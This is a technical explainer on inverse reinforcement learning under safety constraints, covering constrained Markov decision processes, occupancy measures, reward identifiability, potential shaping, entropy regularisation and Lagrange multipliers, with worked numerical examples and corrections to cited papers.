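# What an observed policy reveals about the reward when the agent acts under safety constraints

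## Constrained decision problems and the inference of rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, from an agent's observed behaviour. The observer assumes that the agent acts well by the standard of that function. The inference is harder when the agent also acts under constraints, such as a speed limit for a driver or a cap on exposure for a trading desk, because the behaviour then depends on the constraints as well as the reward.

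Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action and a risky one that earns more, and it takes the risky one 75% of the time. If no rule applies, that figure measures how strongly the reward favours the risky action. If a regulation caps the risky action at 75%, the agent may be choosing it as often as the rule allows, and the same figure fits both a mild preference and an overwhelming one. Observing the agent for longer would not help, since agents with either preference would keep behaving the same way. The numbers come from *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023), which works out which rewards are consistent with an agent's behaviour under such limits.

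### Markov decision processes and safety constraints

The usual model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition law P, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π gives, for each state, the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The reward function r gives a number r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off: at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total,

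E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the expectation runs over the starting state, the agent's own random choices and the random transitions.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the form that Altman gave the problem in 1999, adds one or more safety costs. A safety cost Ψᵢ gives a number to each state and action, exactly as the reward does, and comes with a threshold bᵢ. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's notation, and leaving aside a term that comes in below, the agent's problem is to

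maximise (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ Ψᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ bᵢ for every i.

The factor 1 − γ is a convenience that makes the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to one, so each side becomes a weighted average over time and a threshold is on the same scale as the cost of a single step. The capped agent's case has a single state, a cost of 1 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one, and a threshold of 0.75. A constraint is active if the policy meets it with equality and slack if the policy meets it with room to spare.

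An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that picks a single fixed action in each state, so a pure reward maximiser never needs to randomise. Under constraints, it may have to. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that if some policy satisfies all M constraints of a problem, there is an optimal randomised policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. One constraint, such as a cap on how often the agent takes a risky action, can therefore account for one extra action. If the cap is 75%, a pure maximiser whose reward favours the risky action takes it exactly 75% of the time and takes the safe action otherwise. An observer unaware of the cap would have to wrongly infer that the agent was indifferent between the two actions, however strong its actual preference, because without constraints a pure maximiser mixes only between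 equally good actions.

### Limits in expectation and hard bans

The thresholds of a CMDP limit the expected cost, which is an average over possible runs, so a single run can exceed them. Suppose that an agent may spend at most 10% of its discounted time in an unsafe state. One agent spends 10% of its discounted time there in every run. Another enters the unsafe state at the outset with probability 10% and stays there permanently, and otherwise never enters it. Both agents have the same expected cost, so the constraint does not distinguish between them.

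Other definitions of safety distinguish the two agents. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the limit on expected cumulative cost as one of the most popular formulations and covers six others. One caps the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode. If the cap is 10%, the gambling agent complies, but the agent that visits the unsafe state in every run does not. Another formulation requires the total cost to stay below its threshold with probability one, and the gambling agent violates it.

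A limit on expected cost can stand in for a limit on probability, but it rules out some policies that the probability limit would allow. The probability of at least one unsafe visit is never larger than the expected number of unsafe visits, so capping the expected number also caps the probability. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They describe expected cumulative cost as the common approach, but add that robotics often calls for a limit on the probability of a collision and that the two forms are not equivalent.

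A hard ban on certain states is an extreme case of a CMDP constraint, in which each forbidden state has a cost of 1, every other state has a cost of 0, and the threshold is zero. Because the costs are never negative, an expected total of zero means that the agent has no probability of visiting a forbidden state even once. An observer who sees that the agent never enters certain states may well suspect a rule, whereas a positive threshold produces intermediate frequencies, such as 75%, that are easy to mistake for preferences. A zero threshold also has the technical drawback that no policy can meet it with room to spare.

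When safety limits apply to averages over runs, an observer inferring the reward has to judge the policy as a whole, because what the agent does in one state may depend on what it would have done in states it never reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that under limits on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from wherever the plan has led. The gambling agent illustrates how this can happen. Once it has landed in the unsafe state, its behaviour from there on would break the limit if that run were judged alone, and the policy meets the limit on average only because other runs stayed safe.

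### Early work on inferring rewards

The question of recovering an objective from behaviour is older than machine learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to the control theorist Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal policies reveal the coefficients of a quadratic cost function. In economics, Keeney and Raiffa set out in 1976 to order outcomes by observing choices with immediate effects, and Sargent studied a dynamic version in 1978 using labour demand data.

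Economists also had a reason to infer the reward and not just describe the behaviour. In 1976 Lucas argued that people's decision rules are optimal responses to their circumstances, so a change in government policy changes the rules themselves. A model fitted to the old behaviour then predicts badly, whereas a model of what people are trying to achieve can be solved again under the new conditions. The same applies when a constraint changes. A regulator who wants to know what the agent in the opening case would do under a cap of 90% needs to know its reward, because the frequency of 75% describes its behaviour only under the present cap.

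Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms, two for a policy known in full and one for a finite set of observed trajectories. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to give an artificial agent a reward with which it can learn to behave well in some domain. They also held that a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than the policy itself.

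The central obstacle in their paper is that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they call degeneracy. They used linear programming to pick a reward under which the observed policy beats its competitors by as much as possible. This choice is a convention, since nothing in the behaviour shows that the true reward separates the policies so sharply.

### Ambiguity without constraints

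The simplest example of degeneracy is a constant reward. If every action in every state gives the same reward, every policy has the same total reward and is therefore optimal, so the constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. The same holds in a CMDP for every policy that stays within the thresholds.

Potential shaping is a subtler source of ambiguity, because the rewards it produces can look like meaningful and quite different descriptions of a task. Take any function η that gives a number to each state, and replace r by

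r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, drawn from P(·|s,a). Each step now adds η of the present state and subtracts the discounted η of the next. Along a whole trajectory the additions cancel in pairs, and only η(s₀), the value at the starting state, survives. No action affects the starting state, so the change raises or lowers the totals of all policies by the same amount and leaves their ranking intact. Safety constraints do not disturb this argument, since the reward does not appear in them.

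A small example has two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9, η(A) = 0 and η(B) = 10. The agent can stay in A or move to B, but it cannot leave B.

| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Total if it never leaves A | Total if it moves at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | −8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the original reward, moving gives a positive reward and B gives none. Under the shaped reward, moving gives −8 and B then gives 1 at every later step, rewards that are together worth 9 at the time of the move. The agent moves in both cases, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour which reward is the true one.

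Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such changes preserve the optimal policy. They also proved a converse, that any other transformation, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the decision process. The converse applies to transformations that must preserve the optimal policy in every process. Within one fixed process, many more rewards fit an optimal policy. In the table, for example, a reward of −100 for staying in A would not change the agent's behaviour.

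Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the exact condition for this larger set. A reward r′ has the same optimal actions as the original if some function v of the state satisfies

r′(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] ≤ v(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the optimal actions and for no others. The equalities tie down the reward of the actions that the agent takes. For all the rest the observer gets only an inequality, and their reward may be as low as one likes. A pure maximiser's behaviour shows which actions are best and conceals by how much.

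### Entropy regularisation and the baseline result

Much of the later literature therefore assumes that the agent maximises reward with entropy regularisation, which adds βH to the reward at each step, with a weight β > 0. Here H = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the action probabilities π(a|s), a measure of randomness that is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it takes all actions equally often. Adding βH to the reward is the same as subtracting the convex term −βH from the objective. The CMDP above left out this term, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow to be any convex regularisation.

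The unconstrained problem then has exactly one optimal policy, and Cao and colleagues derive its form:

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β ).

Here Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] is the value of taking action a and continuing optimally, and V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/β) is the value of the state. The agent takes every action with positive probability, and better actions more often. If there is one state and two actions whose rewards differ by 2, the agent takes the better action 98% of the time at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 62% at β = 4. As β approaches zero, the agent's behaviour approaches that of the pure maximiser.

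This form does for the observer what the pure maximiser's policy could not. Frequencies now carry information about amounts, because the ratio between the probabilities of two actions gives the difference between their values. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The observer can compute the first term from the policy. The other two have the form of potential shaping, with the unknown V in the role of η. Cao and colleagues proved that the observer can replace V with any function v. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and under that reward the observed policy is optimal and v is the value function. They did this by comparing v with the value function that the constructed reward produces. The difference between the two must equal a kind of average of its own discounted values, and because γ is below one, the difference must be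 zero.

A reward over n states and m actions consists of nm numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers. This leaves the reward ambiguous by n degrees of freedom, one for each state. With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy supplies 30 of the 40 numbers needed to determine the reward.

A fully known entropy-regularised policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, which is the baseline for the constrained case. Skalse and colleagues reached the same conclusion for rewards that may also depend on the next state. With such rewards, one can also raise the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lower it for another without changing the expected reward. This freedom disappears when the reward depends only on state and action. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits an equivalent earlier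 result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, the economists' counterpart of an entropy-regularised agent. More recently, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended identifiability results of this kind from finite sets of states and actions to general ones.

In the baseline, the observer has to know the transition law, the discount factor and β, and has to see the agent in every state often enough to estimate its action frequencies. The baseline also assumes that the model of behaviour is correct, although Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrators rarely fit any such model perfectly. In the constrained case, the observer also needs to know the safety costs and thresholds; inferring those from behaviour is a separate problem.

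For the agent that takes the risky action 75% of the time, the baseline formula puts the difference between the two actions' rewards at β log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10 at β = 1. Potential shaping cannot change this difference, because with a single state it can only add the same constant to both rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that identification up to potential shaping generally fails once a safety constraint is active. In their example, the true difference is 2, and the agent would take the risky action 88% of the time without the 75% cap. The true reward therefore lies outside the set that the unconstrained formula returns.

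## Describing a policy by how often it visits each state and action

The agent in the 75% example has only one state, so the probability that it takes the risky action is also the share of time it spends on that action. An observer can compare this share directly with the cap. The comparison is harder with several states. How often the agent reaches one state depends on what it does in the others, so a limit on the time spent in that state restricts the whole policy. Researchers therefore describe the policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time the agent spends on each state-action pair.

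### Rewards and costs as weighted sums

For a policy π, the occupancy measure μ has one entry for each state s and action a:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The entries of μ add up to one. If a run ended after each step with probability 1 − γ, μ(s,a) would be the probability that the agent took action a in state s on its last step.

An expected discounted reward is a sum over time. Collecting the terms that belong to the same state and action turns it into a sum over pairs:

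(1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] = Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a).

The right-hand side is linear in μ. The same step works for a safety cost, so each safety limit becomes Σ Ψᵢ(s,a) μ(s,a) ≤ bᵢ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected reward under every reward function (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008, *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*). An observer can therefore work with μ alone when asking which rewards make a pure maximiser's policy optimal.

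Conventions differ on whether to include the factor 1 − γ. Denardo and colleagues leave it out, so their entries add up to 10 at γ = 0.9. Any threshold has to follow the same convention as the entries, but the lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) mix the two. They limit the plain discounted total of a cost to a constant D, then use the same D in a program whose entries add up to one, where the threshold should be (1 − γ)D. At γ = 0.9, the resulting limit is ten times too loose.

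### The flow equations

Most lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one are not occupancy measures, because an agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or if its earlier actions lead there. Let ν₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. The first step contributes (1 − γ)ν₀(s) to the share of time in s. At any later step, the agent is in s only if its previous state s⁻ and previous action a⁻ led there, which happens with probability P(s|s⁻,a⁻). Each step has γ times the weight of the one before it, so summing over all previous pairs gives

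Σₐ μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s⁻,a⁻) μ(s⁻,a⁻).

Each state has one such flow equation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains it as a conservation law, in which the process enters a state at the same discounted rate as it leaves. Adding up the equations for all states shows that the entries of μ sum to one, so this needs no separate condition.

Consider an agent that moves between two states. In A it can wait, which keeps it in A, or go, which takes it to B. From B it always returns to A. It starts in A, and γ = 0.9. The flow equations are

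μ(A,wait) + μ(A,go) = 0.1 + 0.9 [ μ(A,wait) + μ(B,return) ]

μ(B,return) = 0.9 μ(A,go).

Let p be the probability that the agent goes when it is in A, and x the share of time it spends in B. It spends 1 − x of its time in A, so μ(A,go) = p(1 − x), and the second equation becomes x = 0.9p(1 − x). Solving for x gives

x = 0.9p / (1 + 0.9p).

| Probability of going, p | μ(A,wait) | μ(A,go) | Share of time in B |
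|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.476 | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.310 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.526 | 0.474 |

The share of time in B is not proportional to p. An agent that goes half the time spends 31% of its time in B, well over half of the 47% for an agent that always goes. A limit on time in B is therefore nonlinear in the policy's probabilities, although it is linear in μ.

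Potential shaping shifts the total reward of every policy by the same amount. Geometrically, the shaping terms are perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### From an occupancy measure back to a policy

To recover the policy from μ, divide each entry by the total for its state:

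π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ μ(s,a′), with the sum running over all actions a′.

In the second row of the table, the agent spends 0.367 + 0.333 = 0.7 of its time in A, so p = 0.333/0.7 = 0.476.

This formula also shows that the flow equations are sufficient, meaning that every non-negative solution μ is the occupancy measure of some policy that depends only on the present state. To see this, compute π from μ. The totals that μ assigns to the states satisfy the flow equations for an agent that follows π, and so do the shares of time that this agent spends in the states. These equations have only one solution for a fixed policy because γ is below one, so the totals equal the shares and μ is the occupancy measure of π. According to Denardo and colleagues, any policy that uses the agent's history has the same occupancy measure as some policy without memory.

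The division fails for a state the agent never visits, because it would be zero by zero. The problem doesn't arise in the example because B allows only one action. Suppose B also allowed the agent to stay. An agent that always waits in A would then have the same occupancy measure whether it planned to stay in B or to leave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probabilities to all actions in unvisited states, a choice they describe as arbitrary. This lets them treat policies and occupancy measures as corresponding one to one, but strictly, policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches share an occupancy measure. In their 2024 paper they assume that every policy visits every state at some minimum rate. An observer who can choose where the agent starts can guarantee this by giving every state a positive starting probability.

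### Safety limits and the linear program

The occupancy measures that satisfy the flow equations form a convex polytope, a bounded set with flat faces. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits this result to Kallenberg. In the two-state example, the polytope is a line segment because two equations constrain three shares, leaving one free. That share, μ(A,go), ranges from 0 for an agent that always waits to 0.526 for one that always goes.

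Each safety limit adds a linear inequality and may cut off part of the polytope. A cap of 0.3 on the share of time in B corresponds to a safety cost of 1 in B and 0 in A, with a threshold of 0.3. Since the share of time in B is 0.9 μ(A,go), the cap removes every point of the segment with μ(A,go) above 1/3. The remaining points form the feasible set:

F = { μ ≥ 0 : μ satisfies the flow equations, and Σ Ψᵢ(s,a) μ(s,a) ≤ bᵢ for every i }.

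Without regularisation, the agent maximises Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a) over F. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The solution also gives a Lagrange multiplier for each safety limit, which measures the rate at which the maximum would rise if that limit were relaxed slightly. F does not depend on the reward, so once the transition law, the starting distribution, the discount factor and the safety limits are fixed, the observer can compare all candidate rewards over the same set.

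### Why a constrained optimum may have to randomise

Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in B and nothing in A, so its expected reward equals its share of time in B. Without a cap, it always goes and earns 0.474. The cap of 0.3 rules that out, and always waiting earns nothing. These are the only two policies that pick a single fixed action in A, so the agent does better by randomizing. If it goes with probability 0.476, it spends exactly 30% of its time in B and earns 0.3, the most the cap allows.

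A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie with it. Without safety limits, the corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, so an unconstrained agent never needs to randomise. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) add in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that such an agent also gains nothing from remembering its history. In the example, these corners are the two ends of the segment. The cap replaces one end with a new corner at μ(A,go) = 1/3, which lies between "always wait" and "always go", so an agent can reach it only by sometimes waiting and sometimes going.

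Counting equations shows how much an agent may need to randomise. With n states and m actions, μ has nm entries. At a corner, the conditions that hold with equality determine every entry. The flow equations supply n of these conditions, so at least n(m − 1) entries must be zero and at most n can be positive. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this count for problems with long-run averages, and the result is the same with discounting. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one positive entry, which leaves exactly one action per state. An active safety limit adds a condition that can replace one of the zeros, so it allows one more positive entry.

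This gives the bound of one additional action per constraint, which *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves in a more general setting. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a similar bound for trials in which the treatment of later patients depends on earlier results: some optimal policy has at most as many randomised actions as there are constraints. An optimal policy may randomise less than the bound allows. If the cap on time in B were zero, for example, the agent would always wait, and the constraint would be active without any randomisation.

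An observer can also use the count to learn about the reward. Suppose a pure maximiser acts under one active constraint but mixes two actions in each of five states. Its occupancy measure has too many positive entries to be a corner of F, so it lies in the interior of a line segment inside F. Since the objective is linear and the policy is optimal, every point on that segment is equally good. The agent is therefore indifferent among several policies that satisfy the constraint. Mixing two actions in a single state would not support this conclusion, because the constraint alone could explain the mixing.

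The agent can randomise once at the start instead of at every visit to A. Denardo and colleagues show that with K constraints it can draw one of at most K + 1 deterministic policies and follow it throughout. These policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in only one state. The probability of drawing the policy that always takes a given action in A is μ(A,a) divided by the share of time that policy spends in A. For "always go" this is 0.333/0.526, or about 63%, and for "always wait" it is 0.367/1, or about 37%. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies such finite mixtures for processes that eventually stop.

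With memory, the agent in the example would not need to randomise. It could go to B whenever the visit fits within what remains of its discounted budget of 0.3, and wait otherwise. Counting the starting step as step 0, it would be in B at steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 12, and next at step 38, because the first five visits use up 0.298 of the budget. The need to randomise therefore applies to agents whose choice depends only on the present state. The agent with this schedule, the agent that draws a policy at the outset and the agent that goes with probability 0.476 at every visit produce very different runs, but all three have the same occupancy measure. Without regularisation, they are optimal for the same rewards.

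### Regularisation in terms of the occupancy measure

A regularised agent subtracts a convex penalty Ω from its reward at each step, computed from its action probabilities in the current state. With entropy regularisation, Ω is −βH. Written in terms of the occupancy measure, the total penalty is

f(μ) = Σ ν(s) Ω(π(·|s)),

where the sum runs over the visited states, ν(s) = Σₐ μ(s,a) is the share of time in s, and π is the policy recovered from μ. It is not obvious that f is convex, because the policy affects both factors. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, note that a total penalty of the entropy type is in general not convex as a function of the policy, although it acts as a convex regulariser on the occupancy measure.

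The two-state example shows the difference when the penalty Ω is instead p + p²/2 in A, which is strictly convex in p, and zero in B. An agent that always waits has a total penalty of 0, and one that always goes has a total penalty of 0.789, so their average is 0.395. Averaging the two policies gives p = 0.5 and a total penalty of 0.431, which is above that average, so the total penalty is not convex in the policy. Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a policy with p = 0.345 and a total penalty of 0.309, which is below the average.

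Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in their Proposition 3.1 that f is convex whenever Ω is. Consider two occupancy measures and an average of them. In a state that both visit, the policy for the average is an average of the two original policies, weighted by the time each contributes to that state. Because Ω is convex, its value at this averaged policy is at most the average of its values at the original policies, with the same weights. Multiplying by the total time in the state shows that the penalty there is at most the average of the two original penalties. In a state that only one of them visits, the policy stays the same and the penalty shrinks in proportion to the time spent there. Summing over all states proves that f is convex. Earlier work had proved this for special cases such as entropy.

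According to the second part of the proposition, f is strictly convex if Ω is. The published proof covers all non-negative vectors, but the claim is too strong for these. Multiplying μ by a positive constant leaves the policy unchanged and multiplies f by the same constant, so f is linear along the ray through μ. The claim is correct for occupancy measures that share a transition law, discount factor and starting distribution. If two policies agreed in every state that both visit, they would produce the same state transitions from the same starting distribution, so their occupancy measures would be identical. Two different occupancy measures must therefore come from policies that disagree in some state that both visit, and the strict convexity of Ω makes the convexity inequality strict in that state.

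The regularised problem is to maximise Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a) − f(μ) over F. If f is strictly convex and some policy satisfies the limits, there is exactly one optimal occupancy measure, because the midpoint between two optima would be better than either. Each reward then gives a single pattern of behaviour, which the observer can compare with what the agent does. However, randomisation is no longer a sign of a constraint, because an entropy-regularised agent mixes its actions with or without a cap. Going with probability 0.476 therefore does not by itself suggest that any limit applies.

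### Active constraints and unused actions

Before inferring a reward, the observer should check that the measured shares satisfy the flow equations. If an agent in the two-state example seemed to spend 40% of its time going from A and 30% in B, the shares would violate the second flow equation, which requires 36% in B. The error could be in the measurements, the transition law or the assumed discount factor.

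The observer then needs to find out which safety limits are active, which can be done without using the reward, by computing Σ Ψᵢ(s,a) μ(s,a) for each limit and comparing it with bᵢ. At p = 0.476 the cap of 0.3 is active. At p = 0.4 it would be slack, because the agent would spend only 26% of its time in B.

The last part of the description is a list of the state-action pairs whose share is zero. A zero can mean that the agent visits the state but avoids the action, or that it never visits the state. If the agent always waits, the list contains going from A, which it chose not to do, and returning from B, which it never had the chance to do. Under entropy regularisation, the list is empty unless the transition law, the starting distribution or the safety limits force some share to zero, as a hard ban does.

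When a safety limit is active or a state-action pair is unused, μ lies on the boundary of F. The reward can then change in certain directions, beyond potential shaping, without making any other feasible policy better than the observed one.

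## Turning a safety constraint into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier

A government can limit a factory's emissions with a quota or a tax. At the right tax rate, the factory emits exactly as much as it would under the quota, so an observer who sees only its emissions cannot tell which applies. In a CMDP, the Lagrange multiplier ξ corresponds to the tax rate. It is a penalty per unit of safety cost, and the aim is to find the value at which an agent without the constraint would behave as the constrained agent does.

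### The Lagrangian

Write J(μ) = Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a) − f(μ) for the agent's regularised objective and Cᵢ(μ) = Σ Ψᵢ(s,a) μ(s,a) for its expected cost under safety limit i. The Lagrangian adds one term to the objective for each limit:

L(μ, ξ) = J(μ) + Σᵢ ξᵢ (bᵢ − Cᵢ(μ)), with every ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Here μ can be any occupancy measure, even one that breaks the safety limits. A policy that exceeds a threshold pays ξᵢ for each unit of the excess, and a policy that stays below it earns ξᵢ for each unit left unused. Collecting the terms that contain μ gives

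L(μ, ξ) = Σ [ r(s,a) − Σᵢ ξᵢ Ψᵢ(s,a) ] μ(s,a) − f(μ) + Σᵢ ξᵢ bᵢ.

For fixed multipliers, the last sum is the same for every policy, so maximising L is an ordinary unconstrained problem whose reward is the expression in square brackets, or r − Ψξ for short. Standard algorithms can solve this problem, which makes the Lagrangian attractive in practice. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes training on such penalised rewards as a common method, and *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of Lagrangian to train language models under safety constraints.

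Let g(ξ) be the maximum of L over policies, for nonnegative multipliers ξ. For a policy that satisfies the limits, every added term is zero or positive, so L is at least J. Therefore, g(ξ) is at least the best objective value the constrained agent can reach. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize g(ξ). Strong duality means that this minimum equals the constrained agent's best objective value.

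### Why a suitable price exists

For some constrained problems, no fixed penalty weight gives the constrained solution. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, with a small cap on sin x. The solution is the point where sin x reaches the cap. If a penalty replaces the cap, the objective is cos x + c sin x, which is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the cap. If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is further below the cap than it needs to be and cos x is at its largest.

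CMDPs avoid this problem because the average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, used this fact to prove strong duality for general sets of states and actions. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) credits the result for CMDPs to Altman's 1999 book.

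With a single limit, let V(b) be the best objective the agent can reach under threshold b. If we average the best occupancy measures for two thresholds, the resulting measure has the average of their costs, so it satisfies the average threshold. Because J is concave, its objective is at least the average of their objectives. V is therefore a concave function of the threshold.

A concave function lies on or below a straight line that touches it at b. Let ξ be the slope of this line, which cannot be negative because a looser threshold never hurts the agent. Any policy with cost c then satisfies

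J(μ) ≤ V(c) ≤ V(b) + ξ(c − b).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(μ, ξ) ≤ V(b) for every policy, so g(ξ) ≤ V(b). Since g(ξ) ≥ V(b) as well, the two are equal. The multiplier is therefore the slope of V, the rate at which the agent would gain if the threshold rose.

Strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, ensures that the slope of V at b is finite. If some policy keeps the cost strictly below b, that policy still satisfies the constraint when the threshold falls slightly. The point b therefore lies in the interior of V's domain, and a concave function can be infinitely steep only at the edge of its domain.

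The argument also assumes a single transition law. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies agents that must prepare for the worst case among several possible laws. In its example, the lowest g(ξ) is above the constrained optimum, and the two are equal only when the range of laws shrinks to one.

### The same solution under strictly convex regularisation

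Strong duality makes the primal and dual optimal values equal, but an observer needs to know whether the constrained and unconstrained problems have the same optimal policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show in Proposition 3.4 that they do if the regularisation is strictly convex, strict feasibility holds, and the unconstrained problem uses the reward r − Ψξ*, where ξ* is a vector of Lagrange multipliers that solves the dual problem.

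To prove this, let μ* be the solution of the constrained problem, which is unique because f is strictly convex. Then

J(μ*) ≤ L(μ*, ξ*) ≤ g(ξ*) = J(μ*).

The first inequality holds because μ* satisfies the limits, the second because g(ξ*) is the maximum of L, and the final equality follows from strong duality. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so both inequalities must be equalities.

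The second inequality holds with equality, so μ* maximises L at the multipliers ξ* and is therefore optimal for an unconstrained agent with reward r − Ψξ*. Because L is strictly concave in μ, no other occupancy measure is optimal for that agent, which proves the proposition.

Equality in the first inequality means that the terms ξᵢ*(bᵢ − Cᵢ(μ*)) add up to zero. None of them is negative, so each is zero, a property called complementary slackness. A slack limit therefore has a multiplier of zero, so any limit with a positive multiplier is active. An active limit can also have a multiplier of zero if the agent would have incurred exactly that cost without the limit.

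### The multiplier in the one-state example

In the example with a 75% cap, the safe action has reward 0, the risky action has reward 2, and the entropy weight β is 1. If the agent takes the risky action with probability x, its objective is

J = 2x − x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x).

The slope of J is 2 − log(x/(1 − x)), which stays positive up to x = 0.88, the agent's choice without a cap. With the cap, the agent gains from every increase up to 0.75 and has to stop there.

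A penalty of ξ lowers the reward of the risky action to 2 − ξ, and an unconstrained agent then chooses x so that log(x/(1 − x)) = 2 − ξ. At x = 0.75 the odds are 3 to 1, so 2 − ξ = log 3 ≈ 1.10, which gives ξ ≈ 0.90.

By strong duality, the constrained agent's optimal objective should equal the minimum of the dual function. The objective is 1.5 from the reward plus 0.562 from the entropy, or 2.062. The dual function is g(ξ) = log(1 + exp(2 − ξ)) + 0.75ξ, which at ξ = 0.90 is log 4 + 0.676, also 2.062. Raising the cap from 0.75 to 0.76 would raise the objective by about 0.009, or 0.90 per unit of the cap, which matches the multiplier ξ.

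The optimal Lagrange multiplier also has an upper bound, which *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) derives from strong duality. For any strictly feasible policy, the multiplier is at most the best constrained objective minus that policy's objective, divided by the unused part of the policy's threshold. Here the best constrained objective is 2.062. An agent that takes both actions equally often has an objective of 1.693 and leaves 0.25 of the threshold unused, so the multiplier is at most (2.062 − 1.693)/0.25 ≈ 1.48. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to limit an algorithm's search for the multiplier to a finite interval.

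The bound gives no information about a hard ban, where no policy can stay strictly below the threshold. In this example, with entropy regularisation, no finite multiplier can enforce a ban on the risky action, and even a multiplier of 10 would leave it with a probability of 0.03%. Without regularisation, any multiplier above 2 would stop the agent from taking it.

### What fails without regularisation

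Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example B.4 keeps the 75% cap but removes the entropy term and sets the rewards to 0 and 1. The constrained agent takes the risky action 75% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.75. If a penalty ξ replaces the cap, the risky action is worth 1 − ξ. The agent always takes it if ξ is below 1 and never takes it if ξ is above 1. At ξ = 1, both actions are worth zero, so every policy is optimal, including always taking the risky action.

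Strong duality still holds. The dual function is 1 − ξ/4 for ξ up to 1 and 3ξ/4 above that, so its minimum is 0.75 at ξ = 1, which equals the agent's reward under the cap. The paper mistakenly gives this value as 1/2. The multiplier is correct, but the constrained policy is not the only solution to the penalised problem.

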